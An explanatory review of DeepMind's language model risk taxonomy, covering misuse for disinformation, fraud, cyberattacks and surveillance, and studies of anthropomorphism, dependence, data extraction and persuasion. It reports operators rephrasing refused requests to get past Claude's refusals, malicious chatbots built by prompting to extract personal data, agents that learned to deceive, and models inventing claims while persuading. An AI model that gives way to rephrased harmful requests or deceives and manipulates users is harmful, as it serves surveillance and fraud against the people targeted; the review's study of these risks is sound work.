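# Malicious Uses, Human-Computer Interaction Harms and Societal Harms in DeepMind's Language Model Risk Taxonomy

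## What is DeepMind's taxonomy, and how does it classify risks and remedies?

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. It can also produce text, so language models now run chatbots, writing aids and tools that generate computer code. In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which lists 21 risks in six areas. In June 2022, the same 23 authors presented a shorter, revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

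The six areas of the 2021 report are discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards (harm from true but private or sensitive information); misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. Harms in the first three areas come from the words a model produces, such as a slur, a stranger's phone number or a wrong dosage. In the other three, a model can do harm even when it works exactly as its makers intended.

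DeepMind's taxonomy defines each area by a mechanism. Malicious uses arise from people who deliberately use a language model to cause harm. Human-computer interaction harms arise from conversational agents, which are applications that engage a user in conversation. Automation, access and environmental harms arise where language models underpin widely used applications that benefit some groups much more than others. This last definition fits inequality well but environmental harm poorly, because a data centre would use the same electricity and water if everybody benefited equally. The area is a collection of indirect effects that appear once many people use the technology, and the taxonomy describes its risks as more abstract than the rest.

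### How the authors made it, and what they left out

DeepMind released the report, which lists what might go wrong with large language models, on 8 December 2021 together with two technical papers (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021, *Language modelling at scale*). One paper described Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The other described a model design that looks up passages in a large database and needs less energy to train. The report was meant to inform decisions at organisations that work on language models, contribute to public discussion, and guide research on mitigation, meaning any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe.

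All 23 authors had a DeepMind affiliation, and three also had a university affiliation. Laura Rimell is eighteenth in the author list of both versions. Neither version lists individual contributions, so there is no basis for crediting any particular section to Rimell or anyone else.

Work on the taxonomy began in autumn 2020 and ended in summer 2021. According to the 2022 paper, which describes the method more fully, DeepMind researchers from several disciplines first held "horizon-scanning" workshops to list harms that people had already seen and harms that might come. They then searched the literature to fill gaps, reading work on gender studies, philosophy, political science and computer science as well as policy papers and news articles. The introduction to the 2021 report mentions only that the authors collected risks from published sources and their own experience. In both accounts,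 the people who chose the risks worked for a developer. The authors conceded that the taxonomy needed other perspectives, above all those of affected communities, and left that to later work.

The taxonomy covers the risks of operating a model, meaning running it to answer requests after training. It leaves out the working conditions of people who label training data and the supply chains behind the hardware, and touches only briefly on the environmental impact of training. It does not examine benefits, so it cannot show whether language models do more harm than good. It also excludes risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, as well as models that combine text with images or robotics. Risks specific to one application, such as a psychotherapy chatbot, are excluded too, with an exception for general conversational agents. The researchers called the taxonomy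 a snapshot that would need updating.

### Observed and anticipated risks

The taxonomy labels every risk as either observed or anticipated. The 2022 paper defines an observed risk as one for which evidence from language models already exists, and an anticipated risk as one that lacks such evidence but is judged likely enough to deserve attention. For observed risks, the 2021 report calls for a mitigation strategy and tools to test models against a standard of acceptability, while for anticipated risks it calls for more analysis of how likely they are and under what circumstances they matter.

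| Area | Risk | 2021 report | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Observed |
| Malicious uses | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Malicious uses | Code for cyber attacks, weapons or other malicious use | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Malicious uses | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Anticipated |
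| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance or unsafe use of human-like systems | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction | Exploiting trust to obtain private information | Anticipated (one risk with the row below) | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction | Nudging, deception or manipulation | Anticipated (one risk with the row above) | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction | Stereotypes from an implied gender or ethnicity | Observed | Observed |
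| Automation, access and environment | Environmental harm from operating models | Observed | Observed |
| Automation, access and environment | More inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Automation, access and environment | Undermining creative economies | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Automation, access and environment | Unequal access to benefits | Observed | Anticipated |

The three areas held eleven risks in 2021 and twelve in 2022, because the authors split the risk of exploiting users' trust in two. Three were observed each time, but not the same three: disinformation moved up from anticipated to observed, and unequal access moved down. The authors also renamed the last area "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms" and dropped weapons from the title of the risk about malicious code. (The 2022 abstract still counts twenty-one risks in all, but the headings name only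 twenty, since information hazards and misinformation lost one each.)

Weidinger and colleagues did not explain any of these moves in 2022. New evidence explains little of the move for disinformation, because three of the four works they list as evidence for that risk in the 2022 appendix already appear in the 2021 report, which labelled it "anticipated".

A change in wording may have mattered more. In 2021 the labels depended on "real-world manifestations" of a risk, and in 2022 on evidence in language models. An experiment in which readers mistake machine-written news for real news meets the 2022 standard more easily than the 2021 one.

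Even so, DeepMind's researchers did not apply the 2022 standard consistently. Their main text calls unequal access, the exploitation of users and cyber security threats "anticipated", but their appendix lists evidence from large language models for all three. Stereotyping is labelled "observed", but the evidence comes largely from voice assistants and other dialogue tools, most of which, as the researchers noted in 2021, did not run on language models at the time. The labels are therefore rough judgements about the strength of the evidence, and a change of label between versions is weak evidence that anything changed in the world.

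### Remedies and who should apply them

In 2021, DeepMind's researchers believed that every risk in the taxonomy had a feasible path to mitigation. They began with a risk's "point of origin", the stage at which it arises. Their report lists six: the choice of training data, the model's robustness, its formal structure and training process, the computation needed to train and run it, users' intentions, and the accessibility of applications built on it. Malicious uses originate in users' intentions. The automation, access and environmental harms are spread over computation, users' intentions and accessibility. Human-computer interaction harms have no entry in this scheme, although elsewhere the report attributes them partly to training objectives and partly to product design.

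Knowing where a risk originates helps in finding a remedy, but doesn't determine which remedy is best. In the taxonomy's example, a model leaks private data that was in its training data. Developers can remove the data before training, use training methods that limit what the model retains about any one person, restrict who may use the model, or combine these measures. Sometimes a measure far from the origin is more practical. Remedies also vary in scale. A product designer can stop a voice assistant from presenting itself as a submissive woman, whereas resilience against widespread misinformation also requires policy-makers and civil society.

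The authors list seven kinds of mitigation:

- public policy, such as regulatory frameworks and guidelines
- participatory projects, for example to create better datasets
- technical research, for example on more robust models
- research in AI ethics and language processing, which can supply better benchmarks and better data for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples)
- operational measures, such as the limited release of a model or funding for particular applications
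- research management, such as a shift towards particular aspects of language model research
- product design, such as the user interface of a digital assistant

The paper lists these mitigations without ranking them or estimating their costs. It warns that methods for reducing toxic language had been found to bias models against marginalised groups, so a developer who considered only toxicity would have made discrimination worse. It therefore recommends planning mitigations together, with the whole range of risks in view.

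DeepMind's researchers also saw that nobody could yet check most remedies. Many of the risks had no established test, and there was little research on how people behave with powerful conversational agents, partly because researchers in that field had little access to them. Even where a test exists, someone must decide what score is safe enough, and people disagree about that. DeepMind's researchers wanted stricter thresholds where the stakes are higher, and they accepted that no language model might be able to meet them in some very high-stakes uses.

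The taxonomy places much of the responsibility for addressing risks on the organisations that develop the models. The argument is based on how the field worked in 2021. Research turned into products quickly, which left outsiders little time to anticipate problems. Training a model took rare skills and a great deal of computing power. Only a few groups had access to the raw models, so only they could assess the risks early, and often the same organisation built both the model and the applications. The 2022 paper adds that developers can address some risks more effectively during early research and training than in a finished product. The argument is strong as long as developers control access. It applies less once outsiders can run and modify a model on their own machines, because the developer can no longer monitor or restrict what they do with it.

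The 2022 version discusses mitigation in detail only for observed risks. In the three areas covered here, these are disinformation, stereotyping and environmental harm. The other nine risks, including fraud, overreliance and job losses, get at most a sentence or two addressed to their whole area, such as the advice to release models responsibly and monitor their use. Disinformation therefore gained a discussion of remedies when it was relabeled "observed", while unequal access, which lost that label, did not get one.

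### What others built on it

In October 2023, several of the same authors returned to the problem of missing tests. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed evaluating AI systems at three levels: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The idea came from safety engineering, where specialists had learned that checking each component separately does not show whether a complex system is safe. For misinformation, evaluators working through the three levels in turn would measure how often a system produces false statements, study whether its users come to believe them, and examine whether public trust in shared sources of information suffers.

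Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations they found concerned capability, the first level, while 9.1% concerned human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Capability tests cannot assess some of the risks in the table above. They can measure the energy a model uses per answer, but not whether users trust a chatbot too much or what happens to wages. Misuse falls in between, because testers who try to get harmful help from a system learn both what it can do and how hard it would be for a malicious user to get that help.

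The 2023 proposal also spreads responsibility more widely than the 2021 report did. Weidinger and Isaac made model developers mainly responsible for testing capability, application developers and designated public authorities for testing human interaction, and broader public stakeholders for testing systemic impact. Under this division, model developers are no longer mainly responsible for assessing a model's effects on jobs or the climate.

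The taxonomy's most visible descendant is the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected existing lists of AI risks and looked for one scheme that could hold them all. They started from the 2022 paper because it and its related papers were among the most cited in their review, and because its categories were among the most comprehensive. They sorted the collected risks into its six areas, changed the scheme wherever risks did not fit, and repeated the process until it was stable. (A second classification in the repository, by cause, has a different ancestor.)

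The repository sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Six of the domains clearly derive from DeepMind's risk areas. The seventh, on the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, is new and includes systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes. Over 75% of the documents Slattery and colleagues reviewed discuss a risk in this domain. DeepMind had ruled out part of it from the start by excluding distant capabilities. The repository also adds subdomains for security weaknesses in AI systems, competition between developers and failures of governance. It puts overreliance and the exploitation of trust in a single subdomain, while DeepMind treated them as two risks in 2021 and three in 2022.

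The first version of the repository, released in August 2024, held about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Version 4 followed in December 2025 and was still the latest update the initiative listed in August 2026. Slattery and colleagues now count 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The database does not record how likely or severe a risk is. The initiative covers that in separate projects, including a survey of experts and a tracker that sorts reported incidents by risk domain, cause and severity.

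## How did the authors expect people to misuse language models, and what has happened since?

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to help malicious users mostly by lowering the cost of work that once took many paid hours or a rare skill. They also thought that a propagandist or a thief might have to build further tools around a model.

### Disinformation

Disinformation is false information created to mislead. Weidinger and colleagues thought a language model could make it cheaper to produce by writing hundreds of texts, from which a person would pick the usable ones. They were unsure, because some researchers had predicted that hiring people would be cheaper, and nobody knew whether propagandists had a reason to pay for language models when simpler methods were available. The evidence in 2021 came largely from demonstrations. For example, a college student used OpenAI's GPT-3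 to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a technology forum, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it.

They argued that the biggest danger was a false "majority opinion", in which a few people produce enough text to pass for a crowd. Their example was from 2017, when bots flooded a US government consultation on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). The episode is good evidence that the harm exists, but not that better models make it worse, because the bots didn't use large language models.

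Wack and colleagues, in *Generative propaganda* (2025), tested the cost argument on a real campaign. They compared the output of DCWeekly, a propaganda website with ties to Russia, before and after it started using generative AI. With AI, the site produced more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed articles from both periods to 880 Americans and found that the AI-assisted articles were still persuasive. At this one outlet, volume rose without a loss of quality, which counts against the prediction that human writers would remain more cost-effective. The evidence isn't conclusive, because comparing two periods cannot rule out other changes at the site, such as a change in its budget.

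Staffing gives another rough measure. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, described a single operator in rural Bangladesh who had generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories supporting the Awami League party. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The two operations aren't strictly comparable, because the Russian staff also ran fake personas and hundreds of pages, accounts and groups. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi stories reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them.

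That last point recurs in most of the cases. Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps propagandists with volume and translation but not with their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, fits this view. It covers a Russian campaign and an Iranian one, and in both the operators got furthest by borrowing somebody else's credibility.

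The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently had no idea who was behind it, and they, not ChatGPT, seem to have written much of what it published, as Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported. AI-made fakes were a minority of the workload. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one of these they said that they had impersonated an educational authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. After a Polish news outlet covered one such event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who profess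 support for Bandera. (The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their memos are poor evidence on their own.)

The Iranian operators depended more on the model. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their batches of AI-written social media comments drew few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write publishable English a few years earlier. In this case the model improved the quality of the writing, a benefit that the argument about cost doesn't cover.

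Investigators often rate reach on the Breakout Scale, from 1 to 6. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Chinese-origin operation that planted articles in Latin American media, perhaps by paying for them. The operation rated a 4, although its social media posts attracted little real engagement. The closest match to the false majority described in the 2021 report is a Kenyan case in Anthropic's collection. One person had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, many praising a minister, and told it to make them look like spontaneous remarks by ordinary citizens. Anthropic rated the campaign a 1 because it never spread beyond its own network of fake accounts and local influencers.

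A campaign can reach many people without influencing them. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), by the online manipulation researcher Renée DiResta, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but notes that whether these campaigns move public opinion remains an open question. For example, people who are given a DCWeekly article by a researcher can find it persuasive, but the site may still have had few readers.

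In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren, who both worked on the DCWeekly study, said that opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. Their team followed eleven invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's President Zelenskyy, which a Russian campaign spread through influencers over a year and a half. Each story contained a word, such as "Cartier", that people had rarely used with Zelenskyy's name before, so the team could track the story by counting posts on X that contained both. In the week after it appeared, a story accounted on average for about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy. On this view, the campaign succeeds when it changes what people talk about, because politicians mistake that for what people think. Counting posts does not show whether people believed the stories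 or mocked them, or how much AI contributed.

Interviews in Taiwan and India in 2025, with people who make propaganda using AI and people who work against it, also suggest that propagandists use AI for more than deception. Indian influencers and political consultants mostly wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risk. This falls outside Weidinger and colleagues' definition of disinformation, which requires an intent to mislead. In Taiwan, fact-checkers and officials saw outright deception as one part of a broader effort to make certain narratives look more common than they were. This supports what Weidinger and colleagues wrote about false majorities.

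The taxonomy was probably less accurate about the form disinformation would take. It suggested that models might shift disinformation from static texts that go viral towards interactive, personalised messages. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that political actors gain more from large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information than from tailoring it to each reader. This claim bears on the experiments on persuasion in conversation discussed in the next section.

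### Fraud and impersonation

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to save scammers work after the first emails went out, since sending a million of them was already cheap in 2021. Most scams opened with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim answered. A model that could continue the conversation for a few rounds would identify the gullible respondents, so the criminals would spend time only on them. A model could also write a more personal and convincing message to each target.

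Criminals have since tried this. Anthropic (2025) described a service that supplied synthetic identities and a romance scam bot that ran on AI models. The scam networks in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less like a non-native speaker's. The 2021 report did not list fluency in a foreign language among the advantages of language models for fraud, but such fluency may matter more than personalisation to a gang that works across borders.

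However, "might be more engaging" is a judgement about the texts. To find out whether AI makes scams more effective, researchers would have to compare how many people fall for messages written with and without it, which they can't do using only the accounts a company bans.

Criminals also use models for work that victims never see. Anthropic's 2025 cases include a criminal who used AI to sort through stolen data and profile victims, and a shop that sold stolen payment cards. In Anthropic's 2026 collection, a French-speaking operator used Claude to help develop a similar shop with a map of the cardholders' addresses. Weidinger and colleagues focused on the conversation between scammer and victim and gave little attention to the rest of the criminal business.

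They expected criminals to fine-tune a model on somebody's past messages and then pose as a relative or colleague, and this kind of impersonation has since happened in politics. According to Anthropic, an operation linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The operation did not need to train a model on the activist's writing, which would have taken some technical skill in 2021, because a current model can imitate a style when given examples and instructions.

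### Cyberattacks

In 2021, code from language models still needed a person to check and repair it, but Weidinger and colleagues expected that need to shrink. Their main worry, first raised by the developers of a coding assistant based on GPT-3, was that such tools might lower the cost of polymorphic malware, which changes its own features so that security products fail to recognise it. The 2021 report also mentions code for autonomous weapons, and fake reports of software flaws that would waste security analysts' time.

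Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose use of AI agents comes close to the forecast about malware. The agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, checked whether security products had detected the group's tools. They altered and rebuilt any detected tools until the products no longer recognised them. This isn't strictly polymorphic malware, because agents outside the program make the changes. But as the 2021 report predicted, it now costs attackers less to recover when defenders learn to recognise a tool. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

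The forecast also underestimated AI's role in attacks. Weidinger and colleagues wrote about tools that help somebody write code, but in most of Anthropic's cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. One criminal broke into a software company and collected login credentials from more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

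Writing malware is still a common use, however. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This percentage covers only people Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show what share of attacks involve AI or how many of these attackers would have managed without it.

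Anthropic's case studies also call for caution. The company chose them because they were notable and new, and states that they are not typical misuse. It sees only its own platform, and some of its figures come from the attackers, who tend to boast. There is less evidence from other sources, but Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked internal documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy uses generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

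### Surveillance and censorship

Mass surveillance collects so much text that sifting it once took millions of human analysts. Weidinger and colleagues noted that a language model can learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples, so a government could cheaply build a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to find political dissent. Social media companies already used similar classifiers to find hate speech. Cheaper surveillance would also affect people who were never flagged, because people who expect to be watched tend to censor themselves.

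Anthropic documented a case in China in which AI did replace analysts. By 2026, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The operators had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file followed a template that included a heading for anything the state could use as leverage over the person. Some targets were private citizens.

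Weidinger and colleagues predicted this saving, but Claude also translated and summarised text and wrote the reports, as well as sorting text. In Mali, a single consultant used it in place of a team of engineers to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the system to get around that requirement.

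### Do the remedies work?

The natural remedies for misuse are to limit who can use a model, monitor what users do with it, and detect machine-written text after publication. Access limits by country are easy to get around. OpenAI does not serve Russia and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but operators in both countries used VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Limits on the strongest models may work better. Among the cases it reported, Anthropic found only one that involved misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, a case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The company credits the safeguards on those models, though a record of detected misuse cannot show how much went undetected.

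Monitoring does catch people. All of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases above ended in bans, and the Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI to Anthropic. Linvill thinks the Russian operators gave themselves away by having ChatGPT write their internal reports. But a ban often comes after months of use, and it can't undo what the user has already built. The Malian system, which runs on the customer's own machines with a local language model, stayed in operation after Anthropic banned the consultant.

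Weidinger and colleagues foresaw that intent would be hard to judge. A request for an email in the voice of a famous journalist could come from a satirist or a scammer. The Kenyan operator is a real example, since the same person used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. Intent is even harder to judge when users ask for software. Claude refused Iranian surveillance units when they asked openly for profiles or propaganda, but it often helped when they asked for the code of a surveillance tool. Some users rephrased requests that had been refused. A Chinese operator did this with Claude and obtained a document that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". OpenAI's answer, in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, is to look for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging each exchange on its own. This is sensible, but it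 requires a provider that can see the whole pattern.

Detecting machine-written text looks like the weakest of these remedies. When Williams and colleagues tested 13 models on election disinformation, human judges could tell the machine-written texts from human ones only 42% of the time. Developers can build a watermark into a model's output, a statistical pattern that software can later find, but anyone who runs a model on their own machine can leave it out. Even a perfect detector would have missed much of the Russian research centre's output, because people wrote it. It would also flag many honest users who write with AI.

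Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London makes a more general objection to access limits. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), he tested four small models, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring them. Each model played eight political characters, such as an aggressive, sarcastic voice of the far right, in 180 Reddit discussions. The models ran on ordinary hardware and stayed in character well, and the choice of character affected the results more than the choice of model. Their replies became more extreme when they answered counter-arguments. Another program graded all 11,520 replies, so a propagandist could automate quality control too.

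Olejnik's experiment measured whether the replies matched their assigned character, not whether they would persuade anybody, and the program that graded them was a version of one of the four models being tested. The argument about access still holds despite these limits, because open-weight models do not have to match the best closed ones to write convincing political comments.

Olejnik also argued that covert operators would avoid commercial providers, who can expose them, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet confirmed a significant state operation on such a service. The 2026 cases weaken the claim that operators would avoid these providers, since employees of Russian state media and Iranian propaganda institutions were using Claude. But the cases also support Olejnik's reasoning, because the provider exposed them. More careful operators may already run their own models, in which case no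 provider's report would include them. Others can switch providers. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that Russia has used Chinese AI in its campaigns against Ukraine.

Olejnik therefore thinks defenders should target campaigns and the networks that spread them, rather than try to identify which model wrote a text. He suggests looking for accounts whose tone and opinions are too consistent to be human. In one of Anthropic's cases, a network of about 70 fake news sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anyone watching the sites could have noticed this, whichever model the operators used. The approach works for propaganda because people have to see it. A surveillance system like the Malian one can operate out of public view, so neither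 a provider's monitoring nor a search for suspicious accounts would find it.

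## What harm did they expect from conversation with human-like systems, and what have studies found?

A conversational agent can harm a user even when nobody intends it to. Weidinger and colleagues reasoned that because people mostly use natural language with each other, a machine that uses it well may come to seem human. Attributing human traits to something that isn't human is called anthropomorphism. A user may assume that a fluent agent also has empathy, sound reasoning and a stable identity. The user then trusts it too much, and relies on it where that is unsafe or reveals things they would otherwise keep private. In the 2021 report's invented example, an anxious user asks for therapy and the agent replies that it is a fully qualified therapist.

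Weidinger and colleagues cited a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar on "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people respond more socially to a more human-like chatbot even though they know it is a machine. Users in that study also found information from human-like chatbots more credible.

Another worry was that people might hold an agent responsible for what it does if it seems to have intentions of its own, and pay less attention to the company that built it.

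DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that the evidence was thin. A 2019 study by Ischen and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. Customers also tolerated more intrusive questions from service chatbots they found useful. The main example of deception was a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which two AI agents negotiated in ordinary language and learned to deceive because it helped them reach their goals. The experiment showed that deception could emerge without anyone designing it, but not whether it would fool people, since both negotiators were machines.

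### Does a more human-like chatbot win more trust?

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested the first links of this chain in two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with it for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told everyone it was a chatbot and instructed it not to pretend to be human. Even so, 68% of users rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

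The figure for consciousness may be partly due to the question. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% the speed of the replies.

In the second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries each used one of four versions of a chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, a warm and informal style, and varying response times, and it asked friendly questions. The most machine-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Users rated the most human-like version about 0.39 points higher than the most machine-like one on a five-point scale of human-likeness. They then played a game with real incentives in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The two groups entrusted almost the same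 amount (d = 0.002, where 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect), but users sent more messages to the human-like version (d = 0.25).

The added human-like features did not make the chatbot look more competent or intelligent, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think that is why trust didn't rise. The pattern may differ in some countries. Brazilians reported more trust in a human-like chatbot, while Japanese users reported less trust in one version. These differences are only suggestive, because about 100 people used each version in each country.

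The result doesn't refute Weidinger and colleagues, however. Their argument starts from fluent language, and all four versions of the chatbot were fluent, so the experiment shows only what a name and a warm manner add. The researchers also deliberately kept to harmless topics, and entrusting points in a game differs from acting on a wrong answer about medicine.

### Dependence and loneliness

Weidinger and colleagues compared conversational agents to video recommendation systems, which can encourage excessive use. A four-minute chat is too short to test for excessive use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial run at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or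 an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

On average, people ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the holidays. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. The association was largest for dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10, against 0.03 for loneliness). But the researchers did not set how long people chatted, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to chat more.

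A voice seems more human than text, yet for the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were less dependent than people who typed (coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one). Those who typed also disclosed more about themselves. These results count against the simple idea that a more human-like design produces more attachment. But people who used the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for text. If the voice caused the longer use, and longer use increases dependence, then comparing people at equal usage leaves out part of the harm. The advantage of the voices also shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

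A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include people without a chatbot. Its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming four weeks after the trial. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, or a large effect on a few people.

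According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tens of millions of people report using AI companion services, so even a rare harm could affect many users.

### Private information

Weidinger and colleagues described two reasons why people might confide in an agent. People may trust it because it seems human, or they may open up because it isn't human and they don't fear its judgement. Making an agent more machine-like would weaken the first reason and perhaps strengthen the second.

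In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues used only written instructions to turn open models into chatbots that collect personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or one of three malicious ones. One asked for personal data directly, one did something useful for the user first, and one offered empathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences. All three collected significantly more personal data than the ordinary chatbot. More than 90% of the people who used the malicious chatbots disclosed something, most often their age, hobbies or country, and less often their health or income. When the researchers asked for personal data on a form before the chat, 24% of people gave any.

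Much of the gap between the malicious chatbots and the ordinary one arose because the ordinary one rarely asked for personal data. The malicious chatbots asked about equally often, so comparing them with each other reveals more about the role of human-like behaviour. The empathetic one collected less than the other two, but users trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to report giving it false data. Of 40 people whom the researchers caught giving false details, 33 had used one of the two less subtle malicious chatbots and four had used the empathetic one. Warmth therefore seems to make people less wary without making them disclose more. That would suit the scammers Weidinger and colleagues worried about, since false data is of little use to them.

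### Persuasion, manipulation and nudging

The 2021 report discusses nudging and manipulation together, although they differ. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people predictably behave differently, without removing any option or changing the financial incentives much. In the report's example, a user asks what to cook, and the agent replies that it depends on their mood and asks how they are feeling. The user can ignore the question, but the conversation has moved towards private matters.

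Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that, unlike a good argument, bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

The largest experiments so far measured persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

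Personalisation moved opinions by only 0.43 points more on average, though the researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases trained them on details such as age and party. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence helped much more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The 2021 forecast of interactive, personalised disinformation therefore looks right about interaction but mostly wrong about personalisation. The result also supports Olejnik's view that political actors gain more from producing plausible information in bulk than from tailoring it.

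The information was often false. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive, since another model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. The inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of packing many claims into a conversation, but it still leaves users misinformed.

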